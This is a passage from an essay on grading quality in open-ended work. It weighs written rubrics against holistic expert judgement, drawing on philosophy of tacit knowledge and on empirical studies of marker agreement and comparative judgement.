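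A 1970s dispute over police ammunition in Denver is closer to grading because it was partly about values. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Researchers asked policymakers what mattered, had ballistics experts rate the bullets on three criteria, and weighted the criteria equally because nobody could agree on the weights. The chosen bullet was better than the existing one on both stopping power and risk of injury, and all parties accepted it. This doesn't prove that equal weights were correct. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, and any weighting would have picked one of those eight. But scoring the criteria separately helped people who had been arguing about whole bullets find one that suited both sides.

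Sadler considered using the average of several holistic judgements as the benchmark for grades. He objected that this would still check judgements against other judgements, and would give priority to holistic judgement, the method analytic grading was supposed to replace. The Oregon ratings were a benchmark of roughly this kind, and the formula came closer to them than the committee did. But the teachers who gave those ratings had known the students for some time, so the formula was predicting how people would turn out rather than judging finished work.

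The objection also counts against Sadler's own claim that holistic grades are truer. He defended the claim by saying that holistic judges can take more into account, but a judge who can consider everything may still weigh it badly. Noise can also be detected without an outcome to check the scores against. If the manager gives the same report 8 on Monday and 6 on Friday, at least one score is wrong. A crude sum that stays the same each time might be closer to the right score on average.

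The research on formulas does not refute two of Sadler's points. Dawes's claim that no study had shown judges to be superior applied only to comparisons in which judges and formulas used the same codable information. A judge who notices an emergent criterion has information that the formula lacks. The results also describe performance over many cases, so a formula that does better on average can still be badly wrong about report B.

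An organization can use a formula for most work and let an expert overrule it when the result is clearly wrong, but the expert may overrule it too often. Dawes saw a similar problem at a hospital in Ann Arbor, which stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to have done better. The manager is surely right to overrule the formula on report B, but if she also does so whenever a total surprises her, she may bring back the noise the formula was meant to remove.

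### Tests on student essays

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) examined 3,436 exam essays from a British university department. Markers gave each essay a holistic mark and recorded how well it did on seven criteria. The study then used a statistical model to estimate how much each criterion contributed to the marks. For final-year essays, the staff who designed the rubric expected the two criteria for critical thinking to count for 60 per cent, but these criteria contributed about 31 per cent. Knowledge and understanding contributed 52 per cent, against an expected 35. These shares are rough because several of the criteria were strongly correlated.

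The markers may have rewarded knowledge more than they should have, or the rubric's designers may have misdescribed what good markers value. The data are not enough to tell which. Either way, a student who relied on the designers' description would have been misled about how to get a good mark. The study also produced branching diagrams in which the first question was whether an essay scored above 60 for its use of the literature. The method always splits essays at thresholds, and would do so even if markers simply added up points, so the diagrams don't support Sadler's suspicion that markers think in thresholds. The department later replaced holistic marking with a formula.

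Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, had each assessor give every essay both a holistic and an analytic score, and found no significant difference between the two. This counts against Sadler's prediction that the methods would produce different grades for many works even if markers made no errors. The result is not decisive, because the discrepancies he described go in both directions and could cancel out in a comparison of averages. The assessors may also have adjusted one score to fit the other, as Sadler's markers habitually did.

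Counting can also change an overall judgement. One of Dawes's formulas predicts how happy a couple is by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. Dawes reports that the result correlated with the couples' happiness ratings at 0.40 in one study and 0.81 in another, and suggests that the second correlation was higher because people rated their happiness after keeping count. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that researchers should ask about happiness before the couple starts counting. Similarly, a marker who has just scored an essay on seven criteria may form a different overall impression of it than a marker who has only read it.

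A better test would give the same essays to separate groups of markers, one for each method, and examine the essays that the groups graded differently. Other judges would still have to decide which group had graded those essays correctly.

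## Is knowledge of quality impossible to put into words?

Sadler took from Polanyi the idea that words can never express some criteria of quality. If that is right, no rubric can be complete, however long anyone works on it. But people who say they cannot put quality into words may mean any of four things, and the manager's dealings with the analyst include all four.

Part of what she knew was *unsaid*. She could have written in one sentence that important topics need more space, but it had not occurred to her. Other things were *too much work to say*. She could perhaps list every good reason for exceeding ten pages, but it would take her days, and the analyst would not read the list. She can say some things *only with the case in front of her*. If she points to page seven and says "this is too thin", the analyst knows what she means, but he would learn little from the same words in an email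 without the page. Finally, she senses a fault that she cannot name. It may be *unsayable*, or she may find the word for it next week.

In *Tacit Knowledge/Knowing and the Problem of Articulation*, Yu explains a similar division made by the Norwegian philosopher Harald Grimen. People may choose not to say what they know. They may be unable to state it while they are using it, or able to state any part of it but never all of it at once. Or there may be no adequate words for it. Only this last, strong sense involves a limit in principle, and Grimen thought the limit applies to some knowledge, such as knowing what something looks or sounds like.

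Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc, knowing how people use the word "game", and knowing how a clarinet sounds. It would be odd to know the height and be unable to say it, but it is normal to know the sound and be unable to describe it. Knowledge of quality could resemble any of these.

### Polanyi on parts and wholes

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first examples were cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong idea of how she does it.

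Polanyi's explanation concerns attention. A pianist attends to the music while relying on his fingers. Polanyi called the pianist's awareness of the music *focal* and that of his fingers *subsidiary*. Polanyi (1966) says in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that in all such knowledge we attend *from* the particulars *to* the whole they make up. If the pianist switches his attention to his fingers, he may be unable to go on playing. Similarly, someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to the movement of her lips will find that its meaning fades. Polanyi's account would help to explain why Sadler's markers read an essay for its overall quality first and filled in most of the scores afterwards.

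People recognise things in a similar way. A description of a friend's face usually fits millions of other people, yet we can pick the friend out at a glance. Polanyi mentions that British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and that even these likenesses were only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only when they showed him a film of the man walking.

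*Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi's main book on the subject, discusses connoisseurship in its chapter on skills. Wine tasters and doctors learn to discern qualities through long experience under a master, and Polanyi held that they can pass this ability on only by example. He thought rules had some use, but in a passage quoted in the blog post *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he says the rules of an art, which he calls "maxims", can guide only people who can fit them into their practical knowledge of that art.

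The point about attention shows only that a judge cannot describe the particulars while relying on them. She may be able to describe them afterwards, or someone watching her may, so it does not follow that anything is impossible to put into words. Polanyi accepted this, and even thought that analysing a face or a skill could deepen our understanding of it, provided we then put the parts back together.

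Polanyi also relied on an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants began to anticipate the shocks, but when questioned they could not correctly identify the syllables that came before them. Polanyi took this as confirmation that people can know things they cannot tell. But the experiment supports his critics better, because the experimenters knew which syllables they had chosen and could have told the participants in one line.

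Polanyi's argument from anatomy is harder to answer. If all human bodies were identical and a student memorised drawings of a thousand thin slices through one of them, the drawings would fix the position of every organ. But the student would still not know how the organs lie in relation to one another until he had put the slices together in his imagination. A formula for cycling has the same drawback. To correct a tilt, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of the tilt, but knowing this doesn't help her when she is about to fall off.

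In both cases a full statement exists, but the learner cannot use it. Polanyi counted the ability to use it as something the teacher "cannot tell", because the pupil has to supply it by his own effort. In that sense, teachers cannot tell pupils how to do long division either. Sadler needed a claim about quality in particular, but this one applies to nearly everything people teach.

In Polanyi's examples, the cyclist stays up or falls, and other evidence may show whether the patient has the disease, so we can tell that the cyclist and the doctor know something even when they cannot explain it. But a marker's inability to explain a grade looks the same whether she is perceiving quality or following a prejudice.

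### Rules and the people who apply them

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) uses chess to argue that knowing how to do something is different from knowing truths about it. He imagines a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he might apply that one stupidly too. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of assembly instructions, which assume that the reader can use a screwdriver. If every skill required instructions, using the instructions would require more instructions, and nobody could ever begin.

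Ryle concluded that knowing a rule is a kind of knowing how, which people show by acting correctly rather than by reciting it. He called maxims "banisters for toddlers", useful to people who are still learning.

Sadler and Hart also described a regress, in which vague words need further words to explain them. The regresses that Ryle and Wittgenstein described affect precise rules too. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to count up in twos. After 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer another explanation, but the pupil may misunderstand that as well. Wittgenstein held that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that people show they have grasped it this way when they follow the rule in practice. He did not infer that any continuation is as good as any other.

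These arguments apply to every rule, including the ten-page limit, so they cannot explain why some of the manager's rules work better than others. The regress shows that written standards need trained readers, which was already true of the eye-protector standard. It does not show how much training those readers need, or whether they could get some of it from reading.

Ryle wrote that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. He also wrote that experts in fields such as literary style can only show what they know. These remarks are compatible because reading a correct account of why a chef's omelettes succeed does not give the reader the chef's skill.

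Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a form of knowing that. On their account, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She must also think of it in a practical manner, as something to do, so reading a description of it is not enough. They also denied that people must consider a truth before they can act on it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door can open it without first considering that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle on this point, on the grounds that he was attacking the view that intelligent action requires a separate act of considering truths, and that his critics use "knowledge-that" more broadly than he did.

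The outcome of this dispute matters less for written criteria than one might expect. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that the cyclist knows a truth, she might be able to state it only by riding and saying "this is how". Similarly, the manager may know that reports ought to be like *this* but have no sentence that the analyst could use without her.

### Graceful, delicate and unified

Frank Sibley's argument, unlike the regress, concerns a particular group of words. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) begins by distinguishing two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale colours, but telling that it lacks balance takes taste, by which he meant an ability to notice things rather than a liking for them. His list of words that require taste starts with "unified", "balanced" and "integrated", all of which could plausibly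 appear on a rubric.

Sibley agreed that neutral features, such as a particular curve, make things graceful, but he denied that any list of them could guarantee that a thing is graceful. Other concepts have such guarantees, some strict and some loose. Four equal sides and four right angles make a figure square. Intelligence has no strict definition, but skill at chess can only count towards it, and somebody with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress defeats it. "Delicate" lacks even the looser guarantees. A pale, thin, gently curving vase may be insipid instead of delicate, because the two qualities have virtually the same typical features.

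Sibley thought that neither a richer vocabulary nor samples of exact colours and lines would help, because a colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. But a simple written rule can cover a feature that helps in one case and harms in another. Suppose that the value a surprising recommendation adds to a report equals its surprise multiplied by (evidence score − 5). A recommendation with a surprise of 8 adds 32 if the evidence scores 9, and takes away 16 if the evidence scores 3. Sibley's argument therefore also needs his further claim that an aesthetic quality depends on the exact combination of features, so that even a slight change might make all the difference.

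Sibley also imagined a man without taste who works out rules by shrewd observation. The man might often be right, but he would be guessing that a vase was delicate rather than seeing it, and a small change in the vase could ruin his calculations. That objection is decisive for a philosopher who wants to know what "delicate" means, but a university might be happy to employ the man if he were right 98 per cent of the time. It would take an experiment to find out whether he would be. Sibley allowed that rules sometimes work within a narrow range. Among glasses, for example, thinner often means more delicate. A course that sets almost the same laboratory report every year might be able to use such rules.

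Neutral descriptions can also rule out aesthetic words. A picture made up only of a few pale blue and grey bars cannot be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later paper, criticises Sibley's way of describing these negative conditions but agrees that no descriptive properties are sufficient for an aesthetic word to apply. A rubric could therefore reliably exclude some bad work even if it could not guarantee that the rest was good.

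The quality of a warehouse report may be more like intelligence than delicacy, with merits that can only count in its favour. Sibley thought that people learn both kinds of concept from examples, and that even with "intelligent" we may have to refer to cases and precedents instead of formulating rules. But precedents for intelligence illustrate general conditions, so people can argue consistently from one case to the next. If the manager rejects one report for neglecting the lease and accepts another that neglects it just as badly, the analyst can fairly ask her what the difference is.

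### Connoisseurs and critics

Critics talk a great deal about grace and balance, and they often get other people to see these qualities. Sibley listed their methods. They point out neutral features that a viewer has missed, or name the quality and hope that this is enough. They use metaphors and comparisons, or ask how the picture would look if a patch of yellow were lighter. They also repeat themselves and gesture. None of this proves that a picture is graceful, but the viewer may come to see that it is.

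Elliot Eisner, an American professor of education and art, brought this kind of talk into the evaluation of teaching, beginning with *Educational Connoisseurship and Criticism* (Eisner, 1976). In his book *The Enlightened Eye*, he called connoisseurship "the art of appreciation" and distinguished it from criticism, which turns what the connoisseur has perceived into a public form that helps others perceive it. He wrote that a person can be a great connoisseur without being a critic, but no one can be a critic without some connoisseurship.

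The manager was a connoisseur when she rejected the report, and an hour later she had become, to a small extent, a critic. Ryle similarly held that giving good advice takes skills that acting well does not, such as the ability to abstract and express oneself. Someone with a critic's training may be able to put into words some of what seems unsayable. Sadler's markers may have had far more practice at judging essays than at describing them.

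Turner (2012) argues in *Making the Tacit Explicit* that people who put their tacit knowledge into words construct statements for a particular audience, based on what they think that audience will understand, rather than finding sentences that were already in their heads. The manager would explain the report's weakness differently to the analyst, to a lawyer and to her successor, but someone writing a rubric for every future reader has no particular audience to adapt it to.

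Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton argued in *Tacit Knowledge* (2013) that people can articulate tacit knowledge, but only in context and with a demonstration. A craftsman who says "hold it like this" while holding the tool has expressed what he knows, and his apprentice can understand him, but a transcript would lose most of what he expressed. *On tacit knowledge for philosophy of education* objects to their claim that such knowledge can be articulated "from within", arguing that they confuse using concepts with grasping propositions. Even if the objection succeeds, the craftsman has still taught his apprentice something.

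Stella González-Arnal and Stephen Burwood had applied a related idea to universities in 2003. Quality assurance systems required departments to publish the unwritten norms of their disciplines, on the assumption that this would help students and make departments accountable. González-Arnal and Burwood argued that a detailed description of a practice such as assessment cannot always take a publishable form. This still allows another kind of accountability. If a marker goes through an essay with a student and a sceptical colleague and answers their questions, she has explained her grade in public, though she has not produced a document that the next marker could use.

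### Which kind of tacit knowledge?

Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied how scientists learn to build lasers, thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from making it explicit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the other person doesn't already know it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. The obstacle lies in human bodies and brains, since a rider with far more time to react could perhaps balance by following Polanyi's formula. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society and includes the rules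 of its language. Cycling in traffic draws on it, because the rider has to know what local drivers expect of one another. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, describes Collins's individual as a kind of parasite on what the society knows.

Knowledge of quality is mostly relational and collective. The missing instruction about proportion was relational, since the manager only needed to realise that the analyst lacked it. Bodily knowledge matters for wine or pottery, but hardly for board reports. The collective part includes knowing how blunt a report to this board can be, what its members now consider padding, and when a departure from the usual format looks clever rather than careless. These expectations change as people respond to one another's work. A description of them might be accurate when written and out of date three years later, while new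 staff would pick up the change from colleagues without anyone announcing it.

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, considers the relational kind the key to separating the three kinds of tacit knowledge. Anyone who claims that a standard is beyond words should therefore first exclude everything that nobody has yet tried to say. Showing that the rest can never be made explicit is harder. The paper *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) traces Collins's earlier view to his reading of Wittgenstein on rules, and objects that what this reading keeps tacit is no longer knowledge. For example, if a grade is correct only because the community of markers accepts it, the community as a whole cannot be mistaken, and it is unclear what its members know apart from one another's habits.

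### Does quality have a pattern?

In moral philosophy, John McDowell suggested in 1981 that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that a neutral observer could detect. Philosophers call this *shapelessness*. A four-page memo and a sixty-page study may both be excellent reports because they help a board decide well, even though they share no length, structure or topic that poor reports lack. People who care about such decisions can see the resemblance and recognize it in new reports, but someone who did not understand that concern would not know which new reports to call excellent.

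This would limit what neutral words can convey, but quality could still be put into words. "It helps the board to decide well" may be the best short statement of the manager's standard, though it will not help a reader who has no sense of what helps a board.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that right acts must share a pattern in descriptive terms. They start from how descriptive facts change our verdicts. We may think an act wrong because it broke a promise, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. People also learn evaluative words from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If the earlier cases had nothing in common except that people had called them right, they would give the learner no guidance, and any later success would be luck. The same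 applies to a manager who has read two hundred reports and judges the next one with confidence.

In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu replies to a version of their argument which holds that a word applies to things because of how those things are, so they must share some natural feature. Tsu finds the argument unconvincing and thinks shapelessness remains tenable. A defender of McDowell could also say that learners group the reports in similar ways because they already want boards to decide well. The pattern would then lie in how reports affect readers with certain aims, and someone who studied only the reports might never find it.

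The problem may not be special to evaluation either. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that more general factors explain why evaluative classifications seem to go beyond neutral ones. Ordinary words are often hard to define in neutral terms. For example, people can recognize chairs even though it is hard to say what all chairs have in common in shape and material.

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a pattern is not necessarily a usable rule. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, describes moral particularists as denying that any finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could cover all of morality, but even a finite pattern can be useless as an instruction. Suppose the manager judges a new report by its resemblance to the two hundred she remembers, and that each memory covers fifty properties. A full statement of her standard would need 10,000 entries, plus her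 verdict on each report and a rule for how much each resemblance counts. She learned all this from a limited number of cases, and in principle someone could print it. But the analyst could not follow it while drafting, and many entries would be scores for properties such as clarity, which he would have to judge for himself. A one-page summary would be much more useful to him, but it would omit many of the details that decide unusual cases.

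Native English speakers, for example, hear at once that a sentence is wrong, often without being able to say why. Linguists have written down much of what those speakers know in reference grammars of well over a thousand pages, but few people learn to speak from them.

Some patterns have no short description. Twenty yes-or-no properties give 1,048,576 possible combinations, and most ways of sorting these into good and bad can't be described much more briefly than by listing every verdict. But nobody could learn such an arbitrary list from two hundred examples. If people do learn to judge quality from a few hundred pieces of work, then either the pattern is fairly orderly and words can probably convey a good part of it, or much of the order comes from the learners' own background. In the second case, a short description might work well for readers who share that background and badly for everyone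 else.

### What nobody can write down

The arguments give little support to the claim that quality is unsayable in Grimen's strong sense, except perhaps where it depends on how something looks, sounds or tastes. They do support the narrower claim that nobody can write a description of usable length, in neutral terms, that would let a reader with no experience of a kind of work judge every new example correctly. The case is strong for open-ended work, but it rests on thought experiments and examples, not on measurements of how well a good description enables a reader to judge.

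The claim is much less discouraging than "quality cannot be put into words", because written guidance rarely has to meet all those conditions. The manager may use evaluative words such as "padding". Her analyst has written four reports and read others. She would be delighted if he got nine cases out of ten right, and she can point to page seven when he doesn't. Even philosophers who doubt that morality rests on principles find some use for them. Smith (2006) reports in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* that Jonathan Dancy thinks a principle can remind people of the kind of importance a property can have. "Give the most space to whatever the decision depends on" would give the analyst such a reminder, though he would still have to work out how much space the lease should get.

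## Do experts agree about quality, with written criteria and without?

Any attempt to convey the manager's standard assumes that she has one. If an equally experienced colleague called the warehouse report excellent, the analyst might suspect that the manager has only a private taste, and that talk of connoisseurship makes it sound respectable. If experts often disagree like this, there may be no shared tacit standard to write down or pass on.

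Judges can rank works in the same order but disagree about their level. The colleague might rank ten reports exactly as the manager does, but send seven of them to the board where the manager would send three. They agree about which reports are better, but they do not share a standard in Sadler's sense, which is a definite level. Some studies of marking measure agreement about order and others measure agreement about level, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

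### Experienced assessors without a marking guide

*Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, 2016) examined what assessors notice when they tell one student's work from another's. The researchers used a form of the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised to bring out the distinctions people draw without asking them for definitions. The 24 assessors, from 20 British universities, taught psychology, nursing, chemistry or history. Each read five typical student works in their subject. The researchers chose works on the border between an upper and a lower second, the two middle classes of a British degree, or between a B and a C.

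An assessor took three of the five works and explained how two were alike but differed from the third. One historian, for example, contrasted an excellent argument with an adequate one. The historian then rated all five works on that distinction, using a scale from 1 to 5, before comparing another set of three. Because the distinctions came from the work in front of the assessor and not from a marking guide, the method probably gets closer to tacit criteria than asking people what they value.

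Bloxham's *Investigating the mismatch between the policy and practice of assessment judgement* reports how five of the six psychologists ranked the essays. The sixth entered no marks. In the table, 1 is the best and an equals sign means a tie.

| Essay | Psychologist 1 | Psychologist 2 | Psychologist 3 | Psychologist 4 | Psychologist 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4= | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2= |
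| C | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4= | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 4= | 3 | 1 | 4= | 2= |

The psychologists agreed fairly well that essay B was good, and none of them ranked essay A higher than third. But psychologist 5 ranked essay C first and psychologist 3 ranked it last, and the essay that psychologist 5 ranked last was the favourite of two others. The average correlation between pairs of psychologists is only about 0.1. For the chemists, who ranked exam answers, the average is close to zero.

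Part of the disagreement arose because assessors noticed different things. Together they drew 37 kinds of distinction, 13 of which came from a single assessor. The psychologists used 18, but only 7 of these appeared in the written criteria for their subject. Assessors also ranked the distinctions by importance. One historian put argument and breadth of knowledge joint first and good writing last. A colleague who gave a script the same scores but reversed that ranking could give it a different grade.

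Assessors also disagreed when judging the same property. Bloxham examined 17 properties that at least four assessors in a subject had used. Each property was applied to five works, making 85 cases. All the assessors gave roughly the same score (within two points) in only 9 cases, and the scores covered the full range from 1 to 5 in 42. One psychologist gave essay C the best possible score for strength of argument, while another put it at the bottom of a scale that ran from a clear line of argument to a "really confused answer". This is what we would expect from Sadler's claim about levels, because the assessors shared a criterion but set the levels very differently.

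The assessors' rankings seem to agree less than they would for an ordinary pile because the essays were chosen to be borderline. If five essays are about equally good, competent judges will rank them almost at random, but judges with a shared standard would still give all five about the same grade. The historian whose full grid Bloxham reproduces gave first-class marks, the highest class, to three of five essays that were supposed to be borderline seconds. Some assessors also complained that they lacked context, such as the year of study and whether the student had received feedback on a draft. They might have agreed more with that information.

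Teachers' marks have also varied widely in studies of ordinary school work. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) recounts how, in 1912, Starch and Elliott had 142 teachers mark the same English papers out of 100. The marks for one paper ranged from 50 to 97. Almost a century later, Brimi ran a similar study with teachers specially trained in assessing writing, and their marks ranged from 50 to 93. A single outlying marker can widen a range considerably, but the training does not seem to have helped much.

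Adding a second marker is a common remedy for unreliable marking. SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024) describes how a president of the British Psychological Society studied the reliability of marking in his own degree programme. He found that second markers made the results less consistent, and external markers made them much less consistent still because they brought new standards.

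Markers also disagree with themselves. Jönsson and Balan describe a 1930 study by Eells, in which 61 teachers marked the same history and geography answers twice, eleven weeks apart. For most of the answers, only about a quarter of the teachers gave the same mark both times. A teacher with firm private standards would mark consistently, so some of the disagreement between teachers must be noise rather than a clash of standards.

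### When markers consult the criteria

Written criteria can reduce the disagreement only if markers use them. For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud as each marked two assignments by their own students. In almost every case the lecturer reached an overall view of the mark, and nobody gave marks for separate elements and then combined them.

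Lecturers typically placed the work in a grade band early on, then checked that choice and settled on an exact mark. They used written criteria mostly when checking. One lecturer thought an essay was an upper second, then wondered whether it was a first and used the faculty's grid to decide. Others seem to have used the criteria to justify a grade they had already chosen.

Four of the 12 had no written criteria available, and two more had them but did not use them to decide a grade. Five of the six who did were teacher trainers. They may have picked up the habit in schools, where marking by criteria is well established, or from the inspections of British teacher training.

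Lecturers who mentioned criteria while still reading tended to check whether a student had done something, such as explaining her choice of topic or defining the key concept, rather than how well she had done it. So even conscientious use of the criteria did little to determine the grade. A few lecturers openly departed from the criteria. One gave a student some credit for discussing something not in the criteria. Another objected that the grid required only "straightforward broad evaluation and reflection" for an upper second, and thought students should do considerably more.

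The lecturers sounded confident, and in a larger sample of 25 tutors at three universities, Bloxham found a strong sense that people in the same discipline share standards. One tutor saw no point in listing the criteria because they were "rooted in my mind". The repertory-grid study casts doubt on this confidence and also suggests why tutors might remain confident. Its assessors commented that they had few opportunities to compare their standards with those of others in their discipline.

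### Do rubrics raise agreement?

Reviews of the research differ on how reliable scoring with rubrics is. Jönsson and Balan report that a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby found most of the assessments studied fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. *A review of rubric use in higher education* concludes that rubrics can lead markers to a relatively common interpretation of student work. A later review, by Brookhart and Chen, concluded that rubrics can give reliable results if the criteria are clear and focused and the markers are adequately trained.

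These verdicts are compatible because the hopeful reviews describe what rubrics can do under good conditions, while Jonsson and Svingby counted how rubrics had mostly performed. Brookhart and Chen's condition about training also leaves unclear how much of the agreement comes from the rubric itself. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?*, a 2024 interview study of ten examiners, starts from the view that shared criteria do not produce consistent grades for work as complex as an undergraduate thesis. It traces the grades to how examiners understand the rubric and to their own views of what makes a good thesis.

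Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to one of two ways of grading four 12-year-olds who were learning English. Each pupil had written four texts, including a biography and an argument about food waste. One group graded each text as it arrived over a semester, then used those grades to decide an overall grade. The other group received all the texts at once and gave only an overall grade. The scale had six levels, from A to F.

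| Measure of agreement between two teachers | Text by text | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Same overall grade | 66% | 46% |
| Same or neighbouring grade | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The text-by-text group did better on every measure, but two of its teachers would still give a pupil different grades a third of the time.

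The study calls the text-by-text method "analytic", but teachers judged each text as a whole instead of scoring each criterion, so it is not analytic grading in Sadler's sense. Both groups also graded against criteria, so comparing them cannot show what criteria add. The gain may have come from combining four judgements, which cancels some of the noise, much as in the case for formulas.

Both groups of teachers agreed almost perfectly about which pupils were better, and their written reasons drew on much the same criteria, but they agreed much less about the grades. The ranking may have been easy to see because there were only four pupils, who differed in ability.

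*Analytic or holistic* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) repeated the comparison with 74 teachers of English or mathematics. The teachers in the analytic groups again agreed with each other more, although the difference was statistically significant only in English. But the holistic groups referred to criteria more often when they justified their grades, while the analytic groups were much more likely to cite grade levels without naming any criteria. A school that adopted the analytic method for consistency might therefore find that its teachers explained their grades less well.

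### The defence of written criteria

Jonsson, whose 2007 review was discouraging about reliability, later became one of the main defenders of rubrics. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined the evidence behind 93 passages criticising rubrics, taken from 27 publications. With a few exceptions, they found it "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many also assumed that teachers use rubrics only for grading, especially in high-stakes tests, but teachers also use them to guide students who are still working.

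Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, review Panadero and Jonsson's replies to critics of rubrics. Critics say that rubrics standardise teaching, and Panadero and Jonsson answer that high stakes do this, with or without a rubric. Critics also complain that students do only what the rubric asks, and the reply is that research tends to show students using rubrics to understand expectations and manage their own work. Effects on learning vary, as Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*. Panadero and Jonsson also object that the case against judging by separate criteria rests mostly on Sadler's 2009 article, whose evidence is mainly anecdotal.

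That last reply is fair, but some of Sadler's argument does not need a survey. The manager's brief left out proportion, whatever a survey of other briefs might find. In connection with this reply, Campbell and Bokhove also mention *Mark my words* as more empirical work on how assessors mark. The lecturers in that study mostly judged the whole first, which suggests that rubrics have not replaced expert judgement but gives less support to the hope that they make markers consistent.

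Better criteria do not always make agreement easier. Campbell and Bokhove cite Brookhart's advice to prefer "uses a variety of relevant, credible sources" to "has three sources". The first is closer to what a history teacher wants, but two historians may well disagree about which sources are credible, while anyone can check whether there are three. A department that cared only about agreement could get it by choosing criteria that have little to do with quality.

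There is also a case for written criteria even if they don't make markers agree. Bloxham, in *You can see the quality in front of your eyes*, accepts that official accounts of grading don't match what lecturers do. But she thinks it would be no better to tell students that standards are safe because their lecturers are immersed in the discipline, which students would have no way to check.

Unwritten standards may also hide prejudice. Jönsson and Balan cite a meta-analysis by Malouff and Thorsteinsson, which found that markers gave lower grades to members of certain ethnic groups, students who had done badly before, and less attractive students. A rubric will not remove such biases, but it gives a student something to appeal to. For example, if the lecturer who wanted more than "straightforward broad evaluation" for an upper second marked a student down for offering only that, the student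 could point to the grid.

### Comparative judgement

*Comparative judgement* asks judges only which of two works is better. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgement in 1927. He supposed that the same thing strikes a person slightly differently each time, so two nearly equal works will each win some comparisons, while a much better work will win almost every time. The proportion of wins therefore indicates how far apart the works are.

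In the version that researchers now commonly use, each work has a value on a scale. If A has the value a and B the value b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two values are equal, A wins half the time. If A is ahead by 1, the formula gives 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 per cent. A gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Judges supply only the wins and losses, and a computer then finds the values that make those results most likely.

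The formula makes testable predictions. If report A beats B in 73 per cent of comparisons, and B beats C just as often, then A should beat C in 88 per cent. If A beats C only half the time, the judges cannot all be using a single scale. They may, for example, be rewarding clarity in one comparison and evidence in the next.

It does not matter if some judges are harsher than others, because a judge who would take ten marks off every report still picks the same winner. For the same reason, the method cannot show whether a report meets a given standard. The formula uses only the difference between a and b, so adding 5 to every value does not change the result. After judges had compared 200 reports, the manager would know that one was better than 150 others, but not whether it was good enough for the board. Someone would still have to decide where on the scale that standard lies, perhaps by including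 a few reports that people had already judged against it.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons from a range of disciplines. They found that ten comparisons per work are generally enough. They also examined scale separation reliability, a common estimate of how much of the spread in the values reflects real differences rather than error. They concluded that it can stand in for a direct measure of agreement between judges, but that researchers should require at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

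A figure of 0.8 sounds far better than the near-zero correlations among Bloxham's assessors, but the two describe different things. The scale pools the work of many judges, and pooling reduces noise. Suppose that ten judges each score every report, and that any two of them have a correlation of only r = 0.3. The reliability of the average of k judges is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

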